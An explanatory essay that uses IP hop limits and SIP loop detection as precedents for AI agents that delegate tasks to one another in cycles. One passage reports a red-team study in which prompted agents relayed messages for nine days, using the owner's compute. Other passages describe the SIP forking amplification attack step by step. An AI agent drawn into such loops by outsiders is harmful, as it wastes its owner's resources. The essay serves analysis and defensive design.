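# Hop limits and loop detection as precedents for cyclic agent delegation

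## How a delegated task can return to an agent that has already handled it

Internet routers, telephone proxies and mail servers use some form of hop limits or loop detection to avoid forwarding the same message in circles. AI agents that delegate tasks to one another face a similar problem because a task can pass from agent to agent and return, perhaps reworded, to one that has already worked on it. The network methods are old and add little overhead, so they are an obvious place to look for a remedy. Whether they would work depends on how agents pass tasks on.

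### Agents, delegation and A2A

An agent is a program in which a language model decides the next step and can call tools or other agents. In the cycle described in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), the model reads its context (the text available to it) and proposes an action, such as reading a file or sending an email. Other software carries out the action, the result is added to the context, and the cycle repeats. Nobody fixes the sequence of actions in advance. The cycle continues until the task is complete or it reaches a limit on turns, time or money (Hou, Wang and colleagues, *When Agents Do Not Stop*, 2026).

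Delegation is one agent handing all or part of a task to another. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add that the delegate also takes on responsibility and some authority to act, so delegation is more than dividing up a job. They call delegation recursive when the delegate's own job is to find others and assign work to them. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) compares this with delegation in contract law, which transfers contractual duties from one party to another. The comparison is limited because a contract is written before anyone performs it, while a chain of agents forms during the work and becomes harder to track each time a delegate delegates again.

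Inside one company this is manageable. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes an assistant at the cloud data company Eon that routes each question to one of about twenty specialist agents. These agents run in the same service as the assistant, which reaches them through ordinary function calls. Three kinds of agent did not fit this design: one that held production credentials the assistant should not have, one that followed a different release schedule, and agents that customers wanted to connect, whose source code Eon would never see. A company cannot build an outsider's agent into its own program, so it has to call that agent using a shared format that neither side wrote specifically for the other.

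The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is such a format. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 dates from March 12, 2026, that more than 150 organisations support the protocol, and that it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. In the A2A project's documentation, a user starts with a goal, a client agent acts for the user, and a remote agent receives the request. The remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its identity, capabilities, address and authentication requirements. The client reads the card and sends a message, and the remote agent usually opens a task, reports its progress and returns a result.

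An early version of the A2A specification refers to "independent, potentially opaque" agents, which Ghumare explains as meaning that the client cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This appeals to vendors because they can offer a service without revealing how they produce it. But it also means that a client cannot tell from the protocol whether the remote agent will do the work itself or pass it on. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* points out that the client may itself be an agent working on somebody else's task, so that tasks form chains.

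### A request that comes back to the buyer

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent, A, needs a report on the market for industrial pumps. It reads several Agent Cards and sends the job to B, a research vendor's agent. B can write the report but lacks recent order figures, so it asks C, a data vendor's agent. C's list of sources includes A, because the manufacturer also shares its own order data through A and advertises the data on A's card. C asks A for figures on the pump market.

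No agent has made an obvious mistake. A chose a vendor whose card matched the job, B looked for data it did not have, and C consulted a listed source. C used A's card as intended. Schifter reports that at Eon the routing model picks an agent based on the description in its card. The manufacturer wrote its card for customers in general and had no reason to think of its suppliers' suppliers.

What happens next depends on how A interprets the request. A may treat it as a question about its own orders, answer from its records, and let C and B finish their work. Or A may treat it as a request for market research, which it cannot do itself, and ask B again. Little in the request would indicate that A has already handled the task, because the request comes from C in C's wording, and A's own server gives the incoming task a new identifier.

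Network engineers have terms for these two outcomes from the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up telephone and video calls over the internet. A SIP proxy is a server that receives a request and forwards it towards the person called. Rosenberg (2002), in *SIP*, defines a loop as a request that returns to a proxy with its target address and everything else that affects how the proxy handles it unchanged. The proxy would then make the same decision again, so SIP treats a loop as an error. A spiral also returns to the same proxy, but with a change that affects how the proxy handles it. In Rosenberg's example, someone calls Joe, the company's proxy sends the call to Joe's computer, and the computer forwards it to Bob at the same company. The call reaches the company's proxy a second time, now with Bob as its target. This call is valid, and rejecting it would cut off the caller.

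For agents, a task loops when it returns to an earlier agent and nothing has changed that would alter how that agent handles it. It spirals when something relevant has changed. The pump request has spiralled if A answers it from its order records, and looped if A sends B the same commission again. The route up to that point is A, B, C, A in both cases, so someone who sees only the route cannot tell a useful consultation from the start of an endless one.

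An intermediary is any router, proxy, mail server or agent that receives a message or task and passes something on. A hop is one transfer from an intermediary to the next, and the originator is the person or system whose request started the chain, here the manufacturer. A hop limit is a cap on the number of hops. *Diagnostics for SIP 483 Hop Limit Errors* (2006), a draft from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's standards, describes the usual form. The request carries the number of hops it has left, each hop lowers that number, and the recipient returns an error when the number reaches zero. Other systems count the marks that intermediaries have left on the message. A path record is a list of the intermediaries a message has passed through, carried with the message. If C's request carried a path record, A would find its own name at the top.

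Forking means sending one incoming request to several destinations. A SIP proxy forks when it rings a person's desk phone and mobile at once, and an agent forks when it splits a task among several other agents. Amplification is the number of messages sent, calls made or dollars spent as a result of one initial request.

### An endless chain, a multiplied cost, a hidden originator

The most obvious danger is that the chain of delegation never ends. *LCM* (2026), which proposes a way of managing an agent's context, describes an agent that hands its entire task to a sub-agent with an identical prompt. The sub-agent does the same, and the chain grows without any agent doing any work. Because each sub-agent is a fresh copy, a path record that lists individual copies would never show a repeat, but a hop limit would still end the chain. Tomašev and colleagues foresee a different version in markets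 where agents bid for work, with agents that are only marginally qualified for a task passing it back and forth.

Both describe what could happen. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports an observed case, in which researchers tried to push agents into loops that waste resources. They prompted two agents to relay each other's messages, and the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which model providers count and bill text. The episode is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a user was later found to have stepped in every few messages to make the agents write more, and 60,000 tokens is a small number for nine days. It does establish that someone other than the owner could start the exchange, and that it used the owner's computing resources.

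Even a chain that ends can be very expensive, because each pass requires at least one model call and often several. Hou and colleagues describe how a single request can grow into a long run of model and tool calls. They also note that the record of earlier messages grows during the run and that the model rereads it at each step. If every pass adds the same amount of text and the model rereads all of it, the total it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of passes. Repetition may also have effects outside the conversation, such as duplicate support tickets from an agent that files one on each pass.

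Forking makes the growth much steeper. If every agent splits its task among *k* others, and they do the same to a depth of *d* hops, one request produces *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᵈ tasks. Three-way splits to a depth of five hops produce 363. This growth doesn't require a cycle, but a cycle supplies the depth by letting the same agents split tasks repeatedly. SIP had the same problem. According to the RFC Editor's summary, an amendment to the protocol addressed a weakness that let a few legitimate, even authorised, requests trigger massive amounts of traffic between forking proxies. Authorisation didn't prevent this because the proxies could have permission to forward every request in the flood.

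Even a short chain that uses little compute can do damage if the last agent sees only its immediate caller. C receives the task from B, and A then receives it back from C, but the exchange doesn't show either of them that the manufacturer started it. At Eon this affected the answers, because "active customer" can mean different things to different teams and regions, so the right reply depends on who is asking. Schifter found that A2A had no standard place for the asker's identity. Without it, the remote agent answers as a service identity, an account that represents a program rather than a person. Eon worked around this by putting the user's identity in a field meant for grouping related messages, which worked because Eon controlled both ends.

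Between separate companies, the gap may be deliberate. Tomašev and colleagues observe that B may not want its client A to learn who its supplier C is. Any middleman has that interest, but it conflicts with loop detection because a complete path record would reveal C to A. Hiding the originator also makes the other two harms more likely. A would be unlikely to commission the report again if it knew that C's question resulted from A's own order. It is harder for an agent to prove where a request came from than to pass along a name.

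### Why networks are the natural comparison

*The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* (2026), an engineer's essay on tianpan.co, explicitly compares delegation loops between agents to routing loops. In its hypothetical example, a support agent is instructed to hand billing questions to a billing agent, which is instructed to hand service questions back. A customer writes that he paid for support he never received and wants his access restored. The support agent sees a charge and passes the message on, then the billing agent sees a request for access and returns it. Each set of instructions is sensible on its own, and each team's records show a successful transfer to the right department, but the instructions together create a loop, and neither team is responsible for the combination. According to the essay, routing protocols exist in part because local decisions like these can form loops that no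 single device can see.

A chain of vendors' agents resembles a network in that both consist of many intermediaries under different owners, each of which chooses the next step from what it knows locally. Tomašev and colleagues make the same comparison when they warn that, in a long chain, an agent that carries out any instruction it finds acceptable becomes an "unthinking router", and small misunderstandings pass from one agent to the next.

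Neighbouring routers, however, exchange information about the routes they use, which prevents most loops before any packet enters one. Agents lack this protection because an Agent Card describes what an agent can do, but not which other agents it will ask for help. They would therefore rely more heavily on the counter and the path record to catch loops that have already formed.

Those devices depend on a request staying largely the same as it is passed on, which may not happen with agents. A router changes only small parts of a packet's header, the block of delivery information at the front, so a counter stored there survives the hop. A SIP proxy can recognise a loop by comparing the fields of a returning request with those it saw before. An agent, however, writes a new request. B reads A's request for a market report and asks C for order figures, with different words, a different purpose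 and perhaps a different payer. There is no field that would prove a loop if it matched, and nothing ensures that a counter from the old task is copied into the new one. After two such rewritings, it is unclear whether "the same request" still means anything.

Besides proxies, SIP has back-to-back user agents, which accept a request as if they were its final recipient and then issue a new request of their own. The RFC Editor's *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)* reviews ways of detecting loops through these devices, such as putting an identifier in a field that other devices will probably leave alone and checking whether it returns too many times. It describes these methods as brittle because requests fork and some spiral legitimately, which makes it impossible to set an exact threshold, and because another B2BUA further along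 may interfere with the identifier. The last defence it names is the hop limit, which works only if the device copies the remaining count from the incoming request into the new one and lowers it by one.

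## IP: a counter that discards looping packets

The Internet Protocol (IP) carries data across the internet in packets, and every packet's header contains a hop limit. This field is called Time to Live (TTL) in IPv4, the older version of the protocol, and Hop Limit in IPv6. It is 8 bits long, so its maximum value is 255. The router that counts it down to zero discards the packet, whether the packet was looping or just had a long way to go.

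### How packets come to circle

A router looks up a packet's destination address in a table and sends the packet to the neighbour listed there, without determining the rest of the path. If router A's table lists B for some destination and B's table lists A, packets for that destination go back and forth between them.

Some of these loops form when a link fails, because routers near the failure update their tables before those further away, and the tables conflict for a while. *In the loop* (Maier and Ullrich, 2023) reports that such loops usually last less than a minute. Loops caused by configuration errors can last for months or years, because no pending update will correct them.

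Koch's *Make This One Change to Prevent Routing Loops in Your Network* describes a common error of this kind. An internet provider assigns a customer a large block of addresses and sends all traffic for the block to the customer's router, but the customer uses only part of the block. The customer's router also has a default route, which sends any packet without a more specific route to the provider. When a packet arrives for an unused address in the block, the router returns it to the provider, which sends it back to the customer. Both settings are sensible on their own, much like the instructions of the support and billing agents in the tianpan.co essay. The fix is often one line of configuration on the customer's router, a "null route" that drops packets for the block unless the router has a more specific route for them.

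The same fault can occur inside one company's network. For *Network Reconnaissance in IPv6-based Residential Broadband Networks* (2020), Bruns probed the network of Vodafone Kabel Deutschland, a German cable provider. The provider's own routing equipment sent 84 percent of the responses. These were errors for expired hop limits, which suggests that packets were circling between its routers.

Other loops occur only for certain kinds of packet. In *A Global Measurement of Routing Loops on the Internet*, Alaraj, Bock and colleagues found middleboxes (devices such as firewalls that inspect traffic) that send packets belonging to no open connection back upstream, when they should drop them. Packets to more than 6 million addresses looped when they were marked as part of an existing connection, but not when they were marked as opening a new one. Some websites behind such devices opened normally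 in a browser, so an operator who tested them that way would not have noticed the loop.

### What happens at each hop

The sender writes the counter's starting value into the packet header. IANA's *Internet Protocol Version 4 (IPv4) Parameters*, a registry of the protocol's standard values, recommends 64. Under *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* (Deering and Hinden, 2017), each router subtracts one before forwarding the packet, and discards it if the value was zero on arrival or becomes zero. The destination should accept a packet that arrives with zero, since it doesn't need to forward it.

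A router that discards a packet for this reason normally sends the sender a Time Exceeded message through the Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP), which routers use to report errors. Maier and Ullrich note that this message is optional in IPv4 and mandatory in IPv6, although some IPv6 routers don't send it. Routers also limit how many of these messages they send per second, so a sender can lose packets to a loop without receiving an error message.

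Traceroute, a standard diagnostic tool, relies on these reports. It sends a packet with a limit of 1, which expires at the first router, and the error message reveals that router's address. A packet with a limit of 2 reveals the second router, and so on. If there is a loop, the same addresses recur. In one trace published by Alaraj and colleagues, the same two routers reply alternately at every limit from 246 to 255.

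The report goes to the packet's sender, who usually has no access to the misconfigured router and may not know whom to contact. The mechanism does not notify the operator who could fix the fault, which may be one reason so many loops persist.

### From seconds to hops

RFC 791, the IPv4 standard of 1981, originally defined the TTL field as a time limit in seconds (quoted in RFC Editor, *RFC Errata*, 2019). Every module that processes a packet must subtract at least one, even if it takes less than a second, so the value is only an upper bound on how long the packet may exist. A starting value of 255 would therefore allow at most four and a quarter minutes.

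Programmers applied this rule differently. Natalie (1985), in *Time to live values for IP networks*, found it unclear what counted as a module. His own gateways subtracted one when a packet came in and another when it went out, while some older code subtracted five each time. A packet could therefore use up its allowance at very different rates, depending on whose equipment it crossed.

RFC 1812, the requirements for IPv4 routers, still defines the field as a timer. But routers nearly always take less than a second to forward a packet, so the field is "effectively a hop count limit", according to the RFC text reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time to Live (TTL)*. A router that holds a packet for longer than a second may subtract more but doesn't have to. Brian, in *TTL [was Exterior Gateway Protocol]*, a mailing list message, says that this in effect changed the 1981 definition.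 IPv6 then dropped the time requirement. Deering and Hinden give this as the reason for renaming the field, and add that very few IPv4 implementations, if any, had ever enforced a maximum lifetime.

The new name makes clear that the field limits the number of hops, not the time they take. Deering and Hinden say that any protocol that relied on IP to discard old packets should have its own way of recognising them. On the internet the difference is usually small because a hop takes little time. A hop between agents could take hours, and a hop limit would not shorten it.

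### How much traffic a loop still generates

Suppose a sender sets the limit to 64 and the packet enters a loop between two routers after 10 hops. It has 54 hops left, so it crosses the link between the routers about 54 times, and each router handles it about 27 times. If the limit starts at 255 instead, the packet crosses the link about 245 times.

The starting value must be high enough for legitimate packets to arrive. RFC 1812, as reproduced by Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, advises a number more than twice the internet's diameter, to leave room for growth. When a packet loops, those extra hops add traffic. The sender chooses the value, so an attacker can set it to 255.

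Maier and Ullrich calculate the burden on a single router as

*a* = (255 − *d*) / *l*

where *d* is the number of hops from the sender to the loop and *l* is the number of routers in it. For the loops they found, the median was 121.5 in IPv4 and 122 in IPv6. At that rate, 15 megabits per second of traffic, about one high-resolution film stream, becomes 1.83 gigabits per second at the router. A longer loop spreads the work over more routers, but the total number of crossings stays the same. The harm also extends to other traffic, because the routers in a loop often carry packets for destinations that work perfectly well.

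To measure how common routing loops are, Maier and Ullrich traced the route to one random address in each of about 12 million IPv4 blocks and 5.5 billion IPv6 blocks in February 2022. They retested the suspected loops ten times over five days and counted only those that appeared every time. This left 23,208 loops in IPv4 and 30,090 in IPv6. The loops made 0.91 percent of the IPv4 blocks and 2.20 percent of the IPv6 blocks unreachable. Another 7.18 percent of the IPv4 blocks and 23 percent of the IPv6 blocks were reachable only through a router that was part of some loop, so an attack on that router could cut them off.

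These figures are probably too low. Alaraj and colleagues traced all 3.7 billion routable IPv4 addresses twice in April 2022, using only hop limits from 246 to 255, since a packet still travelling after that many hops is almost certainly looping. They found more than 24 million addresses behind persistent loops, and neighbouring addresses often behaved differently. In more than a third of the affected blocks of 256 addresses, at most ten addresses looped, so testing one random address in such a block would usually have missed the loop.

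Routing loops are also an old problem. In *Hidden Treasures* (2019), Rüth and colleagues used error messages collected in one week of August 2018 to count 167,000 distinct loops in 13,900 networks. The count doesn't show that loops have since become rarer, because it did not require a loop to survive ten retests.

An attacker can make a loop worse by forging the sender's address. Some middleboxes answer requests for forbidden websites with a block page. A middlebox in a loop may send this page every time the packet comes round, and every copy goes to the victim whose address the attacker used. Alaraj and colleagues sent suitable packets to their 24 million looping addresses and got amplified responses from 273,201. The median amplification was 2.46, but the highest exceeded 1.4 million. They also mention loops in which the routers never lower the TTL, so packets circle forever. Their method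 could not detect these loops, because a packet that never expires produces no error message. If even one router in the loop lowered the TTL, the packets would eventually expire.

The arithmetic so far assumes that a router forwards one packet for each packet it receives. *Scanning the IPv6 Internet Using Subnet-Router Anycast Probing* (Koch, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2025) reports routers that break this assumption. A bug in the firmware of common router vendors makes these routers copy looping packets, and the copies loop and multiply too. One test packet could bring back more than 250,000 replies from a single router. Eighteen doublings would produce that many, and the packet in the example above passes through each router about 27 times. The counter still stops the loop because it keeps falling in every copy, but the traffic may have grown exponentially by then. The same kind of growth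 occurred in SIP when proxies forked requests.

The scans, most of them from October and November 2024, found loops for 141 million IPv6 blocks, involving 41,000 or 43,000 router addresses (the paper gives both figures). About 11,000 of these addresses also multiplied packets, nearly all by a factor below ten, so the extreme cases come from a handful of machines. The researchers contacted 5,340 network operators, and by May 2025 the number of looping blocks had fallen by 7.7 million, a little over 5 percent. Koch's later article reports loops for 419 million blocks, but it counts smaller blocks, so the figure doesn't show an increase. DENOG (2026), a German network operators' group, announced a talk for June 2026 that described both looping and packet multiplication as still present.

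### Why route checks miss most of these loops

Networks prevent many loops in advance by using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Each network under one organisation's control is an autonomous system with its own number, and each announcement carries a list of the systems it has passed through. If network 1 announces a block of addresses to network 2, the list contains 1. Network 2 adds its number before passing the announcement to network 3, and network 3 does the same when it passes it on. If the announcement comes back to network 1, network 1 finds its own number in the list and rejects the route.

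This is a path record, but it travels with the route announcement. Packets that later use the route carry only the 8-bit counter, which adds far less overhead than a list in every packet. The check works at the level of whole networks, so it cannot detect two routers inside one network that forward the same packets back and forth. Maier and Ullrich found that about 91 percent of persistent loops, in both versions of IP, involved only one autonomous system.

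The check can also miss a loop between two networks. In Koch's example, the customer may properly announce its whole block to the provider in a list that contains only the customer's number, so the provider has no reason to reject it. The loop forms because the customer's router has no route for the unused part of the block and falls back on its default route. Alaraj and colleagues also note that lists with repeated loops in them appear in BGP announcements and can lead to loops across several networks. Prevention therefore reduces the number of loops, and the hop limit discards packets caught in the rest.

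### Why a router can safely discard a packet

A router can apply the hop limit without the packet's full route, a record of earlier packets, or any assurance that other routers' tables are correct. The method therefore needs few resources and is very general, but it is crude because it treats a long path and a loop alike. It can discard a packet that is on a long but valid path, which is acceptable in IP because losing a packet does little harm.

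RFC 791 treats each packet as independent of the others. A packet uses some network capacity on its way, but normally nothing acts on its contents until it reaches its destination. If it is lost, the sender can send the same data again. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries much of the internet's traffic, does this automatically when the recipient doesn't confirm that the data arrived. The second attempt will probably succeed if the loop was brief. If the loop is permanent, the sender eventually gives up, having lost time and bandwidth but with nothing to undo.

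By the time an agent's task reaches a hop limit, it may already have had effects that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a sent email. In the pump example, B might have paid C for the order figures before C asks A for them. Discarding C's request at the limit does not return B's money, and restarting the job could make B pay twice.

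## SIP: Max-Forwards, path comparison and limits on branching

A SIP proxy copies a request on purpose whenever it forks a call, whereas routers that copy looping packets do so because of a firmware bug. SIP has a hop limit much like IP's, and for several years the standard required no other protection against loops. In 2005 three engineers showed that, with the recommended hop limit, a single call could generate more than 10²¹ requests.

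### How a call finds a phone

A SIP address such as sip:bob@biloxi.com, an example from Rosenberg, belongs to a person, who may use several devices. Each device registers with a server at Bob's provider by reporting where it can currently take calls. When Alice calls Bob, her phone sends a request to his address. The proxy responsible for biloxi.com looks up his devices, writes a device's address into the request as the new target, and forwards it. If Bob has registered two devices, the proxy can fork the request in parallel by contacting both at once, or in sequence by trying the second after the first fails. Bob can also register another SIP address as a destination, even one at a different provider, so two addresses can point to each other.

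SIP's hop limit is a field called Max-Forwards. A proxy that receives a request with zero hops left normally returns error 483, "Too Many Hops". Rosenberg recommends a starting value of 70, which the designers considered high enough that no request would fail in a network without loops, and low enough to limit the resources a loop could consume.

The error is less informative than the one an IP router sends. Lawrence, Hawrylyshen and Sparks (2005), in *Problems with Max-Forwards Processing (and Potential Solutions)*, sent a request that could travel only one hop past the first proxy. The reply did not identify the server that had rejected the request, so they could not tell whether the first proxy had chosen the wrong route. In their experience, the usual cause of the error was incorrect routing, often a loop, and rarely a destination that was too far away. They proposed that the rejecting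 server return the headers of the failed request, which would show the path the request had taken.

The request already contains that path. Before forwarding the request, each proxy adds an entry with its own address to the top of a list called Via, and the reply returns through the same proxies in the reverse of the order the request took. The list is therefore needed to route replies, whether or not it is used to detect loops, and a proxy that left itself out would not receive the reply.

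A proxy that finds its own address in the Via list has handled the request before, but this may be a legitimate spiral, like the call that Joe's computer forwarded to Bob at the same company. The original SIP standard of 1999 had a loop check that wrongly reported spirals as errors. The 2002 version described a corrected check but made it optional, and relied on Max-Forwards instead. Robert Sparks, who co-wrote it, called loop detection "optional and even arguably undesirable" in an email exchange that Gurbani, an engineer at Bell Labs, published that August. He objected that the check usually used more resources than the extra messages it prevented would have. His objection is reasonable if each proxy forwards a looping request to only one destination, because the loop then produces at most 70 messages.

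### One request that becomes 2⁷¹ − 1

*Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that needs two proxies, P1 and P2, with two addresses on each. The attacker uses four ordinary registrations to make both P2 addresses destinations for each P1 address, and vice versa. A call to one of the P1 addresses, a@P1, then triggers the attack.

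P1 forks the call to a@P2 and b@P2. P2 forks each of those requests to a@P1 and b@P1, which makes four, and P1 turns the four into eight. None of the addresses leads to a phone, so nobody can answer, and the requests keep doubling until Max-Forwards reaches zero. After *h* hops there are 2ʰ requests in the newest row of the tree. Adding up all the rows, from the original call to the 70th hop, gives

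1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁷⁰ = 2⁷¹ − 1

or about 2.4 × 10²¹ requests. The last row contains just over half of them, so each additional hop roughly doubles the total. Max-Forwards works as intended here, since no request travels more than 70 hops, but it places no limit on how many requests make the journey.

A forking proxy has to remember each request until it receives a final reply. Near the end of the attack, the two proxies together would have to track at least 2⁷⁰ open requests. If this takes longer than the proxies' timers allow, timeout errors and cancellations spread through the same tree. The attacker can also add a victim's address to every fork, even if the victim doesn't use SIP.

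One version of the attack needs only one account on one server. The attacker registers two destinations for an address, both of which are the address itself with a different meaningless parameter added to the end. The server compares the parameters when it stores the destinations, so it keeps both, but it drops the parameters when it looks up where to forward a call, so both destinations lead back to the same account. The caller may not know about the registrations, and an administrator could create the same arrangement by mistake.

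Lawrence and colleagues tried a variation at SIPit 17, an event where developers test whether their SIP products work together. They started with six proxies, each forking to all the others. Two dropped out within minutes, and two of the remaining four occasionally crashed and restarted. These two still had their registrations after restarting, so they rejoined the attack. Sparks and colleagues infer that stopping such an attack on the open internet might require all the affected operators to coordinate.

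All the proxies in the test capped Max-Forwards at 20, a value that no specification recommended and that the 2005 draft attributes to "folklore" among developers. After several hours, the testers extrapolated that the scenario would finish in just under 10 days. Sparks and colleagues write that it would have taken 3 trillion years with a limit of 70, which seems too low by a factor of ten. Going from 20 hops to 70 adds 50 doublings, a factor of about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which turns 10 days into about 31 trillion years. Three trillion matches a starting point of one day, which the 2005 draft gives for a system ten times as fast as the test proxies. The later standard seems to have repeated the result without mentioning the faster system.

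### How a proxy tells a loop from a spiral

The 2008 standard requires a proxy that forks a request to check that the request is not looping. A proxy that forwards a request to only one destination may skip the check. The recommended method uses the Via list.

Before forking, the proxy computes a hash of every value that affects where it will send the request. These values include at least the target address as it arrived and any Route entries used, which list proxies that the request must visit. The hash is a short number that will almost certainly differ if any of the values differ, and the proxy writes it into its own Via entry. When a request arrives, the proxy searches the Via list for entries with its own address. If one contains a hash, the proxy computes a new hash from the request in its current form and compares the two. If they are equal, the proxy would make the same routing decision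 again, so it rejects the request with error 482, "Loop Detected". If they differ, the request is spiralling and the proxy continues processing it. The proxy doesn't need to store anything for this comparison, because the old hash comes back inside the request.

In the attack with four addresses, the check reduces the traffic to 14 messages (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) after the original call. P1 sends two requests to P2, which sends four back. P1 rejects the two for a@P1, which it has already handled, and forks the two for b@P1 into four. P2 rejects two of those and forks the other two into four more, all of which P1 rejects. Sparks and colleagues say that even one proxy performing the check would have stopped the attack immediately.

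If every proxy checks for loops, the work grows with the square of the path length. The *k*th proxy inspects *k* Via entries, so a path through *n* proxies requires *n*(*n* + 1)/2 inspections, or 2,485 for 70 proxies. This is far better than letting the number of messages double at each hop, and the total is usually lower because few of the proxies on a path fork requests. *An Efficient Loop Detection Algorithm for SIP Proxies* (Campen, 2006) proposed a check whose total work would grow only in proportion to the number of proxies, but the draft expired.

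Loop detection works only if the proxy hashes the right values. Gurbani noticed in 2002 that the method described in Rosenberg's standard included the topmost Via entry, which belongs to the caller when a request first reaches a proxy but to the last proxy in the loop when the request returns. The hashes would therefore never match, and the proxy would treat every loop as a spiral. Sparks answered that the formula suited proxies that did not check for loops. Such a proxy needs a new identifier on each pass, because otherwise the next proxy would mistake the looping request for a retransmission and ignore it until it timed out. But the standard presented the formula as advice for detecting loops.

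Leaving out a value that affects routing has the opposite effect, because a proxy can then report a loop where none exists. A mailing list message about Campen's proposal, *draft-campen-sipping-stack-loop-detect-00, top route headers and spiraling*, gives an example with three proxies. A phone sends a request through P1 to P2, and P2 sends it back through P1 on the way to P3. On both visits to P1, the first Route entry is P1 itself. A proxy that hashes only this entry and the target address would report a loop, although the next stop has changed from P2 to P3. Campen replied on the same list that legitimate spirals come up "all the time in the real world". For instance, a proxy may send a call for Bob to an application server, which returns it with Bob's address unchanged so that the proxy can ring his phones. Campen had considered another way to stop forking loops but dropped it because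 calls like this would have triggered it.

A programmer can list the fields that a proxy's routing code reads, but can't make such a list for an agent, because any word in the model's context could affect where it sends a task. If the agent hashed the whole context, one reworded sentence would make a loop look like a spiral. If it hashed only the task's topic, it might reject a useful return visit, like the request for order data in the pump example.

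### Ten addresses and 9,864,100 requests

The loop check acts only when a request returns to an address it has already visited. An attacker with more addresses can delay that point. Suppose the attacker has three addresses, and each forwards calls to all three, including itself. A call that starts at address 1 can follow five paths without repeating an address: 1, 1-2, 1-3, 1-2-3 and 1-3-2. The proxy sends three more requests at the end of each path, so the call generates 15 requests in total even though the proxies detect every loop.

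With ten addresses there are 986,410 such paths and ten requests at the end of each, so one call produces 9,864,100 requests. An eleventh address would raise this to more than 100 million. The loop check works correctly throughout, because each visit to a new address is a spiral by SIP's definition. Sparks and colleagues considered it "quite feasible" to get enough addresses for this, and noted that some services required only an email address to open an account.

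### Max-Breadth: a limit on simultaneous branches

The 2008 standard therefore adds a second number, Max-Breadth, which limits how many branches of a request can be active at the same time. The recommended starting value is 60. Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues (2007) chose 60 in *Limiting the number of concurrent branches for a Session Initiation Protocol request* because it equals 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 and so divides easily. A proxy that forks a request in parallel must divide the number among the copies. Forwarding the request to only one destination leaves the number unchanged, however many hops the request travels.

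In one of the standard's examples, a request arrives with a Max-Breadth of 4 and five hops left. The proxy forks it in two, and each copy gets a Max-Breadth of 2 and four hops. Two more proxies each fork their copy in two, which makes four requests, each with a Max-Breadth of 1 and three hops. No proxy can fork these requests in parallel. Each can continue along a single path until its hops run out, so there are never more than four active branches.

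A proxy without enough breadth to contact all its destinations at once can try them in turn, send the list back to the caller, or return error 440, "Max-Breadth Exceeded". When a branch ends, its share becomes available again. A proxy with a Max-Breadth of 4 and eight destinations can contact four at once and try the fifth as soon as one of the first four fails.

This reuse lets a legitimate call reach all eight destinations, but it also lets an attack continue, because every failed branch makes room for another. A proxy with a Max-Breadth of 1 can still work through the whole tree one branch at a time. If 60 branches are active and each sends a request every tenth of a second, the ten-address attack would produce 600 requests per second for about four and a half hours, still totaling 9,864,100 requests.

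Spreading out the traffic helps protect the proxies' memory and gives operators time to notice the attack and disable the accounts. But every new call has its own allowance of 60, so an attacker can add calls until the combined traffic becomes unmanageable. Sparks and colleagues acknowledge this and say that preventing it would require further work on the protocol.

### The limit on the total that SIP turned down

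The designers had considered a stricter rule under which a finished branch would not return its share of Max-Breadth. The 2007 draft left the question open. According to the 2008 standard, this rule would limit one call to as many transactions as its initial Max-Breadth, at most 60 with the recommended value. If hops without a fork still use up none of it, each of the 60 branches could travel up to 70 hops, so a worst case of 4,200 requests seems more accurate. Either limit is fixed in advance, however many addresses the attacker controls.

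The designers rejected the rule because it would "dramatically change the potential reach of requests" and, they believed, break existing deployments. In the example with eight destinations, the proxy could contact four of them and never try the rest, so the call would fail if Bob was at the fifth. They accepted a weaker defence so that ordinary calls would still reach people.

Lawrence and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2005, dividing Max-Forwards itself at every fork. A request with 70 hops left would become two requests with about 35 each, so the total number of forwarded requests could never exceed 70. This too would have reduced the reach of calls. If every proxy forked in two, a request could travel only about six hops, or three with three-way forks. They argued that most networks fork at only one or two proxies on a path, which would leave a more useful 17 hops for two-way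 forks and 7 for three-way forks. The 2008 standard nevertheless kept depth and breadth as separate numbers.

Four other proposals failed for different reasons:

- Lowering Max-Forwards would have shrunk the attack exponentially, but a cap low enough to help might have stopped legitimate calls. Even at 20 hops, the original attack produces about 2.1 million requests.
- Some people argued that providers could rely on their logs and sue attackers. The designers replied that the attack could crash the servers before anyone retrieved the logs, and that the arrangement might be accidental.
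- Allowing a device to register only itself as a destination would have prevented addresses from pointing to one another. The designers thought the necessary mechanisms were not yet developed enough.
- Abolishing forking would have removed the problem completely. A server would return a list of destinations, and the caller's device would contact them itself. Rosenberg's rules already forbid a device to try the same address twice in such a search. The designers judged this too extreme a change to the architecture.

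### Gateways that erase the history

All these defences depend on numbers and marks that travel with the request. A call can leave a SIP network through a gateway to the ordinary telephone network and re-enter SIP through a second gateway. If its history is lost on the way, it returns with a fresh hop limit and an empty path record. Sparks and colleagues warn that neither Max-Forwards nor loop detection can stop such a loop. If proxies on the SIP side also fork the call, Max-Breadth doesn't limit the number of simultaneous messages either, because each return starts with a new allowance.

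Back-to-back user agents, which answer a request and issue a new one, can cause the same problem without leaving SIP. The 2002 standard treated the new request as if it came from a new caller, so the device could reset Max-Forwards to 70. According to Kaplan and Pascual's 2014 IETF standard for these devices, this led to endless loops "numerous times", usually after a configuration error, and caused service outages. These failures happened in working phone networks, whereas the exponential attack is documented mainly from a test.

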